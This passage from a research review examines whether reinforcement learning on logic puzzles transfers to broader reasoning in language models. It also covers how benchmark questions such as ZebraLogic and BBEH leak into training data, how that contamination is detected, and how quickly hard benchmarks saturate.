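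The evidence of transfer between kinds of puzzle was better. Training on all seven kinds produced better results on zebra puzzles, sudoku and graph connectivity than training on each of those alone. For cryptarithms, magic squares, and knights and knaves, training on just the kind being tested worked better.

### From grid puzzles to olympiad problems

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used much harder mathematics and kept it out of the experiment's training. This makes their results easier to interpret than those of the earlier Enigmata project, which mixed mathematics problems with its 36 kinds of puzzle.

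They used OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with no previous reinforcement learning, and four kinds of grid puzzle (Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies). The model couldn't solve any of the test puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate correct worked solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then applied two versions of reinforcement learning. The plain version rewarded correct and partly correct grids, and the other added a novelty bonus for correct solutions containing steps the model would previously have been unlikely to produce.

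The table gives accuracy on a single try and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries. OlymMATH-Hard contains 100 olympiad-level problems.

| Stage of training | OlymMATH-Hard, one try | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzles | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
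| Plain reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| With novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

Puzzle training clearly raised the scores. The rise from 16 problems to 36 is about three standard errors, and the gain on AIME is larger. But most of the AIME gain came before reinforcement learning began, when the model was learning to imitate a much stronger model's reasoning. That stage raised single-try accuracy from 9.4% to 27.0%. The model may have benefited more from the stronger model's reasoning methods than from the puzzles themselves.

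The extra benefit of the novelty bonus is uncertain. The model trained with it solved 16 OlymMATH problems that the plain version missed but missed nine that the plain version solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that the 32-try score measures the limit of what a model can solve, so a rise means that the model can solve new problems. They say a rise in single-try accuracy could instead mean that the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. But 32 tries are too few to show that a problem was previously beyond the model. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will solve it at least once in 32 tries about 15% of the time. If that chance rises to 1.4%, it will do so about 36% of the time. The whole increase could therefore come from problems that the model could already solve, though rarely.

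To study how the model's written working changed, the researchers trained a classifier to label passages as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis, backtracking and so on. Before training on puzzles, the model's working on OlymMATH-Hard averaged 2.8 labelled passages and almost never included backtracking. After imitation, it averaged 19.6 passages. Plain reinforcement learning then doubled the length of unbroken runs of setting up, computing and checking, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The novelty bonus restored all of the backtracking and some of the hypotheses.

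There is little evidence that the novelty-trained model solved the extra problems because it abandoned bad approaches more readily, although doing so plausibly helps with both puzzles and mathematics. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, three of its 24 successful attempts contained the sequences that the researchers used to identify recovery from a bad approach.

The skill also carried over to larger Bridges grids. The model had practised on grids of up to 7×7. On 8×8 grids, it produced 185 correct solutions after imitation and 1,181 after plain reinforcement learning. Like the result on eight-person knights and knaves, this shows transfer only to larger versions of the same puzzle.

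### ReSyn and SynLogic on BBEH

If transfer depends on variety, more kinds of puzzle should help. Collections of hand-written puzzle generators are fairly small. *SynLogic* has 35 tasks, and Reasoning Gym, another 2025 collection, has about 100. *ReSyn* instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the generators and the programs that check the answers. After filtering, 418 kinds of problem remained. The researchers drew 16,000 questions from these, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and tested it on BBEH.

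After training, *ReSyn*'s model answered 14.3% of BBEH's questions correctly, up from 11.2%. The abstract reports this gain of 3.1 percentage points as a 27% relative improvement, which sounds larger because the starting score was low.

| Comparison | Score | Advantage of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 11.2% | 3.1 points, or 27% |
| Always giving a task's commonest answer | 13.1% | 1.2 points, or 9% |
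| Giving a randomly chosen answer from the same task | 8.8% | 5.5 points, or 62% |

Training added about 140 correct answers on BBEH's 4,520 questions, but the model still got only about 54 more right than a rule that doesn't use the question. Its lead over random answering, which scores 8.8%, more than doubled, from 2.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The 27% figure is also correct, but it is large mainly because the starting score was so low.

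Always giving the most common answer is a slightly unfair baseline, since it requires the answer key to find out which answers are common. A model that scores below it may still be doing some reasoning. But the comparison does show that 14.3% is a very low score, and that the 27% gain shouldn't be taken to mean that the model now solves a quarter more of the problems that matter.

The trained model did significantly better than the original on six of the 23 tasks and worse on one. It beat the rule of always giving the most common answer on seven tasks, up from three for the original. Its mathematics scores also rose, from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME. These results are some of the better evidence that varied puzzle practice has wider benefits.

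The evidence that variety itself helps is mixed. With the total number of questions held at about 16,000, training on 25 kinds of problem gave 71.2% on BBH, 100 kinds gave 69.9%, and 400 kinds gave 75.2%. Each figure appears to come from one training run.

*SynLogic* (2025) reports that its best model beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by six points on BBEH, and that adding its puzzles to training on mathematics and coding problems improved generalization. The two models were trained differently, so the six-point lead doesn't measure the effect of the puzzles. A smaller SynLogic model shows little sign of transfer. According to figures collected in *ReSyn*, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 8.0% on BBEH and 10.0% on AIME, against 11.2% and 9.8% for a Qwen model of the same size without this training. The SynLogic scores come from a separate evaluation, so the lower BBEH score may be partly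 due to a different method of extracting answers.

### From mathematics to logic grids

If mathematics and logic puzzles draw on a common ability, practice at mathematics should also help with puzzles. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), using models that included LIMO and s1.1. Each is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained further on a small set of questions with long worked solutions, in which the solver often checks and corrects earlier steps. LIMO's 817 questions were all mathematics. Most of s1.1's 1,000 were too, but a few came from standardised tests in subjects such as law and logic.

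As a control, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in s1.1's training set, then trained the original model on the same questions with the shorter solutions.

| Model | ZebraLogic accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.4% | 683 |
| LIMO, long solutions | 44.5% | 2,710 |
| s1.1, long solutions | 37.0% | 2,971 |
| s1.1, shortened solutions | 21.1% | 529 |

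LIMO, trained on 817 mathematics problems, gained 18 points on logic grids and improved on every other non-mathematical test in the comparison, including science questions, reading-based logic and programming. In the control, training on the same questions with shortened solutions made the model worse at logic grids than it had been before, so mathematical content alone doesn't produce the gain.

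Short solutions had mixed effects on a smaller model as well. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a mixture of ordinary conversation and mathematics with short solutions, its ZebraLogic score rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, but its scores fell on six of eight non-mathematical reasoning tests.

Specialised training can also damage reasoning in other areas, and some researchers now use BBEH to check for this. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on questions and answers in chemistry, physics or translation, without worked solutions. To measure what the model lost, they averaged its harmonic mean on BBEH with its scores on AIME mathematics and a set of programming problems. Training all of the model's parameters reduced this average from 42.2 to 33.6 when it was trained on chemistry, 16.3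 on physics and 6.9 on translation.

Some of this loss probably comes from the models writing out less reasoning. On chemistry questions, the original model wrote about 2,500 words of reasoning and properly completed its reasoning section in 88% of attempts. The chemistry specialist did so in 9%, and those sections averaged 233 words. When Tu and colleagues updated only some of the model's layers, it still reasoned at length, and its average on the unrelated tests fell much less, to 44.0 after chemistry training and 39.1 after translation training. Training can therefore lower a reasoning score by discouraging the model from writing out its reasoning, while LIMO's training seems to have had the opposite effect.

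### Rival explanations for the gains

The leading alternative to the idea that puzzles teach general reasoning is that training on them helps by making models write longer working. The answers from Xie's model grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 during training, and Zhou's shortened solutions removed the benefit for logic grids. Xie and colleagues argue that length isn't the cause, because when they compared two training runs, accuracy rose in the one where answers got slightly shorter and didn't improve in the one where they got longer. But the runs also differed in settings and puzzle difficulty, so the comparison only shows that longer answers aren't enough to improve accuracy.

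A model that learns to work for longer has learned something about reasoning, because reasoning well includes checking steps and trying alternatives. A habit that helps with mathematics, logic grids and science questions is also general in a useful sense, but it isn't specific to puzzles. If mathematics problems can teach the same habit, a rise in ZebraLogic scores may show only that the model has acquired it, and a model that already works at length may gain much less from further practice.

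Some of the gain may come from formatting. *ReSyn* found that an earlier evaluation had put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 62.7% on BBH because the marking program missed correct answers that were phrased slightly differently. Clearer instructions and more flexible marking raised the same model to 70.4% without any training. That 7.7-point difference is nearly as large as the 9.3 points that ReSyn's training added when the prompt included no worked examples. With three examples in the prompt, training added only 2.8 points, though formatting may not explain the whole drop, since the examples may have supplied a method as well as a format.

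The training may also draw out abilities that a model already has. LIMO was trained on 817 problems, which seems too few to teach a model deductions it couldn't make before. Maniparambil and colleagues chose their starting model partly because it already had mathematical knowledge that better search and checking could put to use.

Zhou's results for reinforcement learning on mathematics also fit this explanation. After the training, Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that hadn't had instruction training, rose from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA, a test of logical reading. Its answers stayed almost the same length, so longer working doesn't seem to explain the gain. The mathematics training may mainly have taught the base model to answer questions properly, since the ordinary instruction-trained version scored 65.4%.

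If practice on puzzles makes a model use its existing knowledge more effectively in mathematics, that is transfer, unlike learning a trick that works on only one puzzle. But it doesn't show that the puzzles created a new ability to reason, because the practice may have drawn out an ability the model already had.

Overlap between the training puzzles and the test is a more serious problem for claims about BBEH. ReSyn's pipeline began by giving a language model one question from each BBH task and asking it for related topics. The list includes "Dyck Words", "Custom Operators", "Boolean Evaluation" and "Time Scheduling", which all have close counterparts in BBEH. *ReSyn* argues that keywords of one or two words are unlikely to leak test questions. That is probably right for individual questions, but the ReSyn model may still have been trained on the same kinds of task. Its 10-point gain on Causal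 Understanding is harder to explain this way, since nothing on the list is about causation. Overlap with BBEH also can't explain the improvement on GSM8K and AIME.

Each of these explanations suggests a control that could help to separate it from the others.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Longer working | Prompt the untrained model to work for as long as the trained one | The gap between them closes |
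| Better formatting | Train another copy with rewards for layout alone | It gains about as much as the puzzle-trained copy |
| Existing abilities drawn out | Give the untrained model thousands of tries at each problem | It already solves nearly all the problems that the trained model solves |
| Overlap with the test | Remove every training puzzle that resembles a test task | The gain disappears from those tasks |

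Researchers could combine these controls in one experiment. They would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on puzzles, mathematics or layout alone, repeat each run several times, and test every copy on tasks unlike any it trained on. If the puzzle-trained copies did best on those tasks at equal answer lengths, that would be strong evidence that puzzles teach something general. If the mathematics-trained copies did equally well, the benefit would probably come from practice at long, checkable problems of any kind.

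## How test material reaches training data

ReSyn's training puzzles could help a model on BBEH without including any BBEH questions, because some of them were the same kinds of task as BBEH's. Contamination occurs when training data includes test questions, or material similar enough to raise the score without improving the ability being tested. The closer the material is to the test, the more it undermines the score.

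### Exact copies, shared templates and similar puzzles

Training data can overlap with a test in three ways:

- They may contain the exact question and its answer, such as a ZebraLogic puzzle with its completed grid. A model can then learn the answer by heart.
- They may contain new questions from the same template. If a developer runs ZebraLogic's generator again, the wording, clue types and answer format match the test, but the solutions are new.
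- They may contain the same family of puzzle from a different generator, with its own wording and format.

*The Bicameral Model* (2026) suggests how much a shared template can raise scores. Its developers trained a system of two linked language models on logic grid puzzles from their own generator, with 10,000 new puzzles in each of 40 rounds. The system solved 93.2% of fresh puzzles from that generator but only 64.7% of ZebraLogic, which uses different formatting and categories of values. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so the template may not explain the whole gap.

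Lin and colleagues designed ZebraLogic to minimise data leakage, and a puzzle generator makes it easy to avoid exact copies because it can produce new puzzles for every test. But ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles are a fixed, published set that anyone can copy. Generators also make the other two kinds of overlap more likely, because they can produce unlimited practice puzzles with correct answers.

### Half of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data

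In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles, with their solutions, in the reinforcement learning set. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since fixed the error.

The copies seem to have raised the score only a little. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% after its first stage of instruction training, 28.4% after a second stage that taught it which answers people prefer, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the second stage's data, so they attribute that stage's 10.4-point gain to better general reasoning. They attribute the last 4.5 points to training on the test, though the rest of the reinforcement learning may have contributed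 too. If the model had memorised every copied solution, it would have scored at least 49.5%. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct grid but doesn't show it the solution, which probably limited how much it memorised.

The researchers also deliberately contaminated the model by training it on half of ZebraLogic, using worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves. In other runs, they rewrote the training puzzles first. As a control, they used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

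| Practice material | Practised half | Other half | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% (all puzzles) | 50.1% |
| Exact puzzles | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrased puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Shuffled, paraphrased and with new values | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |

Training on half of the ZebraLogic puzzles also raised the model's score on the other half, so it learned more than a list of answers. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that reach the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. ZebraLogic is a doubtful example because many puzzles in the other half were already in Olmo 3's training data. The control questions were also about science, which is too unlike logic grids for the flat control score to be much evidence about related benchmarks.

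The rewritten puzzles called for the same deductions, so it is surprising that they didn't help. The researchers tentatively suggest that the rewriting made both the puzzles and the worked solutions too different from the test. Training on a family of puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score.

### Zebra puzzles in other training sets

*SynLogic* includes zebra puzzles among its 35 tasks. Its developers wrote generators for 33 of the tasks but copied the zebra puzzles from Lin and colleagues' open data. They checked that no puzzle in their generated data was identical to a test question, but it is unclear whether that check covered the copied zebra puzzles. Their main results include BBH and BBEH but not ZebraLogic. If the copied puzzles include test questions, however, later developers who train on the set could report inflated ZebraLogic scores.

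Overlap with BBEH matters more for SynLogic's own results, because its developers chose some of their tasks from BBH and BBEH. The model may therefore have practised some of the kinds of task in BBEH, where it had a six-point lead. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the AI company MiniMax, which helped build SynLogic, used the same framework to make about 53,000 puzzles of 41 kinds for its reasoning model.

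Other projects use similar puzzles from different generators. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) took 20,000 zebra puzzles with four houses and four attributes each from Reasoning Gym. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained models on two other sets of logic puzzles and included zebra puzzles in its tests. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which introduced the open training set GURU, described zebra puzzles as "less likely to appear in pretraining data" than other problems. That may have been true at the time, but it is a much less safe assumption for models trained since.

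### Where BBEH's questions came from

Kazemi and colleagues published the questions and answers for BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) on GitHub, where anyone collecting web text could copy them. Much of the material was already public, because the researchers based almost half of the tasks on earlier datasets.

| BBEH task | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | A 2023 dataset by some of the same researchers, with longer chains of inference |
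| Causal Understanding | Causal stories from two 2023 collections |
| Dyck Languages | A 2023 collection of worked solutions with mistakes |
| Linguini | A 2024 dataset of the same name |
| NYCC | *New Yorker* caption datasets from 2022 and 2024 |
| SARC Triples | Reddit posts and replies, grouped in threes |
| Spatial Reasoning | A 2023 dataset, with longer problems added |
| SportQA | The hardest part of a 2024 dataset |
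| Time Arithmetic | The 2024 Test of Time benchmark, with questions chained together |
| Web of Lies | LiveBench for one part, new puzzles for the other |
| Zebra Puzzles | A 2024 puzzle set, with distracting clues added |

These sources give a model different advantages. A model that has memorised which Reddit replies people labelled as sarcastic could do well on SARC Triples, even though the groups of three are new. For Zebra Puzzles, the advantage would come from practice on similar puzzles. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), the source of that task, generated 320,000 puzzles and used all but 15,000 of them for training. A model trained on them solved 91.2% of the held-out puzzles completely.

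No one seems to have published direct evidence that a model was trained on BBEH's own questions. There was plenty of opportunity, but the early results show no obvious sign of it. The four lowest scores for o3-mini (high) were on NYCC, Linguini, SARC Triples and SportQA, which all reuse published material. If the model had memorised the answers, these tasks should have been among its best.

Later models have had more opportunity to train on test material. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 74.4% on BBEH, gives January 2025 as the cutoff for pre-training data, the bulk text that a model learns from first. BBEH came out just after that, so the pre-training data should not include the benchmark itself. But it could include the earlier datasets, and the cutoff doesn't cover the later stages of training, when developers add practice problems. The card describes filters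 for harmful, personal and low-quality material but none for test questions. Google DeepMind may have used one, but readers can't check.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark builders put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files before training. BIG-Bench has one in each task, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). A model could not guess the string, so one that can produce it must have trained on some text that contained it.

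Several models can reproduce BIG-Bench's canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 without chat training, reproduced it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, found that Gemini 3 Pro could do so reliably. Its follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds Claude Opus 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to the list.

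This shows that the safeguard failed, but it is weak evidence that the models trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about benchmarks, where a model could have learned it. The evidence for GPT-4 is stronger. In a test of 19 BIG-Bench tasks, quoted on jmason.ie, GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four. None of the four is in BBH, but OpenAI said in 2023 that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's success against the human raters on BBH may therefore be partly due to exposure.

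Canary strings work only if every developer filters for them and everyone who copies a question copies the string too. Google chooses not to filter for them and looks for the text of benchmark questions instead. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* objects that this misses benchmarks Google didn't think to exclude, as well as online discussions of particular answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the filter should catch such discussions whether or not they contain the string. A developer can use both methods.

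### Overlap filters, hidden answers and fresh questions

An overlap filter compares the training text with the test questions. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for any run of 13 words that appeared in both. Such a filter should catch exact copies if developers use it to check every dataset against every benchmark. The Olmo team filtered its data, yet half of ZebraLogic remained in it.

Filters are much worse at catching pairs of questions that have different wording but the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues collected such pairs for two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, and tested the filters that several developers have described. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

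These near-copies can raise scores. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten murder mysteries from one half of MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that call for deduction. On the other half, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained without the mysteries. Each mystery appeared in four versions, matching the researchers' estimate of the rate of near-copies in real training data. But the mysteries made up 5% of the training set, a lot of practice at one kind of puzzle, so accidental contamination may have a smaller effect.

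Benchmark builders can also publish the questions and keep the answers secret. This helps when the answers come from human judgment, as in a task that asks which *New Yorker* caption is funniest. It offers little protection for a logic grid puzzle, because anyone can use a solver to work out the answer from the clues. A private test set hides the questions as well, but then outsiders can't check them for errors.

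Using new questions is the best protection against exact copies of test questions in the training data, and new puzzles are easy to generate automatically. But a model can still be trained on other puzzles built from the same template, and the new questions can enter training data once someone publishes them.

### How researchers detect contamination

When the training data are public, researchers can search them. Spiesberger and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the training texts closest to each test question. They used a language model to judge whether a sample of these texts contained the same problem as the test question. Checked against human labels, the model identified at least 96% of the equivalent or identical pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. It did worse when the training text matched only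 part of a problem, missing 30.4% of those pairs for CodeForces.

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test the model instead. One method is to cut off a question and ask the model to finish it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the model wrote the rest word for word and whether it then gave the right answer. In one example, the model saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly.

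| Model and test | Question completed exactly | Correct answer from the partial question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

MATH-500 is an older set of 500 competition problems, while this version of LiveMathBench came out after Qwen2.5. The contrast is very strong evidence that Qwen's developers had trained it on MATH-500's questions, probably by accident. The method can give false positives if the missing part of a question is short. Neither model could have seen the 2025 AIME problems, but when shown 80% of each question, Qwen completed 16.7% of them and Llama completed 10%. The method also fails to detect a model that learned a reworded version of a question.

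ZebraLogic would suit a test in which a model is given the first clues of a puzzle and asked to write the rest. Every clue in a ZebraLogic puzzle is necessary, so the earlier clues never imply the later ones. A model that could regularly complete the list would almost certainly have seen the puzzles in training.

Comparing old questions with new ones is simpler. If a model does much better on last year's exam than on this year's, it may have seen last year's, but this year's may also be harder. Generated puzzles avoid that problem because the same program can produce a new set at the same settings. But with 1,000 old and 1,000 new puzzles, a gap of less than about four points could easily be sampling error, so the 4.5 points that Olmo 3 may have gained would be barely detectable. The comparison also can't show whether a model practiced on other puzzles built from the same template, because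 that would raise both scores.

Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) recommends one called Min-K%, which averages the log probabilities of the least probable words in a passage, say the lowest 20%. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words, so a high average suggests that the model has seen the passage before. The test can mislead when text is predictable anyway, as with puzzles written from templates.

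A model may also memorize the order of the questions in a file. To test this, a researcher compares the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to many shuffled orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has only a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%, so the false alarm rate is known in advance. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it would not detect training on a file whose questions the developer had shuffled first.

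### "Reasoning or Memorization?"

Wu and colleagues tried to explain why several studies had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama models gained little or nothing. A model that improves without being told which answers are right must already have had something useful to draw on, which could have been strong mathematical ability or a memory of the test.

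To separate the two, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, built from random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. No model could have seen these problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time, with different kinds of reward. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards improved it little or not at all, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

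They also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. The training method limits each update to roughly 0.8 to 1.2 times a token's previous probability, and pushes the probability back only when it goes beyond those limits. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it back from both. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pushes it down. On average, random rewards therefore make the model's likely outputs even more likely, including memorised answers.

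The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the tests is strong, but the explanation for why random rewards raised its scores is less secure. Wu and colleagues say their results rule out strong mathematical ability as the cause, but their new problems were long decimal calculations, which differ from competition mathematics in other ways too. Random rewards might strengthen a habit, such as setting out a solution as code, that helps with competition problems but not with long calculations. New competition problems would have been a closer test. Some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came only from formatting, because even before this training the model scored much better without the standard chat layout.

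The contamination also weakens some of the evidence that puzzle practice transfers to mathematics. Xie's knights-and-knaves model and the ReSyn model both started from Qwen2.5 and gained on AIME problems from 2024 or earlier. Given 60% of each question, the base Qwen2.5-7B model completed four of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME and about a third of those from AMC. Puzzle training might have made these models better at using solutions they had partly memorized. Maniparambil's results are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from an Olmo model and include the 2025 AIME.

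### When practice counts as cheating

Training on the exact test questions, even by accident, makes a score unreliable. The Olmo team did this by mistake, and outsiders found out only because the team published its data. Developers who don't publish their data may have made the same mistake unnoticed.

Practice on a puzzle family is different because it can teach a real skill. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own work, that developers may not need models that handle unfamiliar tasks if they can train on every common one. A model that has practised a million timetables and can write good ones is useful, and it would be odd to call that cheating. The researchers accept this, but say developers should then state openly that they no longer keep training and testing separate. They add that even very thorough coverage of known tasks may not amount to the ability to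 handle new ones.

Whether it is fair to train a model on similar puzzles depends on what the developer claims. If a developer trains a model on thousands of logic grids and says that it is good at logic grids, a high ZebraLogic score supports the claim. If the developer offers the same score as evidence of general reasoning, the training matters a great deal, and not disclosing it is misleading.

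Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. For ZebraLogic, this could be a deduction test that has a different structure and answer format and that the developer has not used for training. A gain on both would be better evidence of reasoning than a gain on ZebraLogic alone.

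## How fast hard benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is useful only while its scores still separate good models, and for many benchmarks that period is short. The best ZebraLogic score rose from 81.0% in early 2025 to more than 97% before the end of that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and that tests meant to stay difficult for years saturated within months.

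### A formula for saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a better kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel's slides on the study (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example.

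To measure saturation, they take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, on a benchmark with n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. The index S equals 1 when they tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues treat an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

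The √n in the first line is unusual, because the ordinary formula for independent questions divides by n. Dividing by √n treats 1,000 questions as if they were about 32, which makes the standard error 5.6 times as large. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise hardly ever look saturated. The choice has some merit because scores also vary with the prompt and the marking, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation, but it has a large effect on the index. The last column of this table recalculates five of the study's examples with the ordinary formula.

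| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index in the study | Index with the ordinary formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

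Akhtar and colleagues made the same comparison across their whole sample. The two versions of the index ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but when benchmarks were sorted into five bands, the versions agreed on the band for only 18.3% of them. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also leaves out the second condition. The study uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%, which looks more like stagnation than saturation.

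### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports from major AI developers and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those that were text-only, well documented and widely used, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. For each of the final 60, they recorded 14 properties, including its age, size, answer format and who wrote the questions. On their index, 29 of the 60 had high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

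Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The rate was 42.9% for those released in the previous two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The result for the number of questions comes partly from the index's formula, which gives a benchmark with more questions a lower index for the same scores.

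According to the study's abstract, expert curation affects resistance to saturation, but making test data public does not. Both findings are weaker than they sound. Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their test data private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Four benchmarks are therefore too few to show whether keeping test data private helps.

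Hiding only the answers did little to slow ZebraLogic's saturation. *SymStep* (2026), which tests a method for checking logical steps, reports that the public release contains no solutions, so its researchers derived them with a solver. Scores on the benchmark still rose to 97%.

Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differed in age overall, which Akhtar and colleagues say could still affect the comparison. Experts may also write harder questions, and that difficulty would delay saturation regardless of who wrote them.

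The study lists BBH as unsaturated and cites it as an example of a durable expert-curated benchmark, even though leading models had already passed 90% on it. The most likely explanation is outdated leaderboard data. Once developers stop reporting results on a benchmark, its leaderboard stops changing and the top five may still include weak models, so an abandoned benchmark can appear less saturated than one still in use. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit new models.

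The study found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 benchmarks built from templates and the 46 others, or between multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. All these comparisons come from a single snapshot. Tracking each benchmark from its release and adjusting for its initial difficulty would give better evidence about what makes a benchmark last.

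### ZebraLogic since o1

Skaisgiris and colleagues checked ZebraLogic's official leaderboard in June 2026 and found o3-mini (high) still in first place with 91.7%. Other models had already scored higher. LLM Stats, which collects developers' reported results, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B Thinking at 97.3%, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking at 95.5% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a chat model rather than a reasoning model, at 95.0%.

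The leading model failed only 27 of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles. The largest size group has 200 puzzles, each with more than a billion possible arrangements. Even if all 27 failures were in that group, the model solved 173 of the 200, or 86.5%. In early 2025, o1 solved only 42.5% of the puzzles in that group.

This refutes the claim that the "curse of complexity" reflected fundamental constraints on language models, at least for the puzzle sizes on which Lin and colleagues based it. Training on similar problems may explain much of the improvement. Alibaba's reinforcement learning for the Qwen3-VL models included logical reasoning problems with checkable answers, and ZebraLogic's own puzzles have appeared in another developer's training data. But a fundamental constraint would limit a model even after such training. If training does explain much of the improvement, the 97.3% score is weaker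 evidence of general reasoning.

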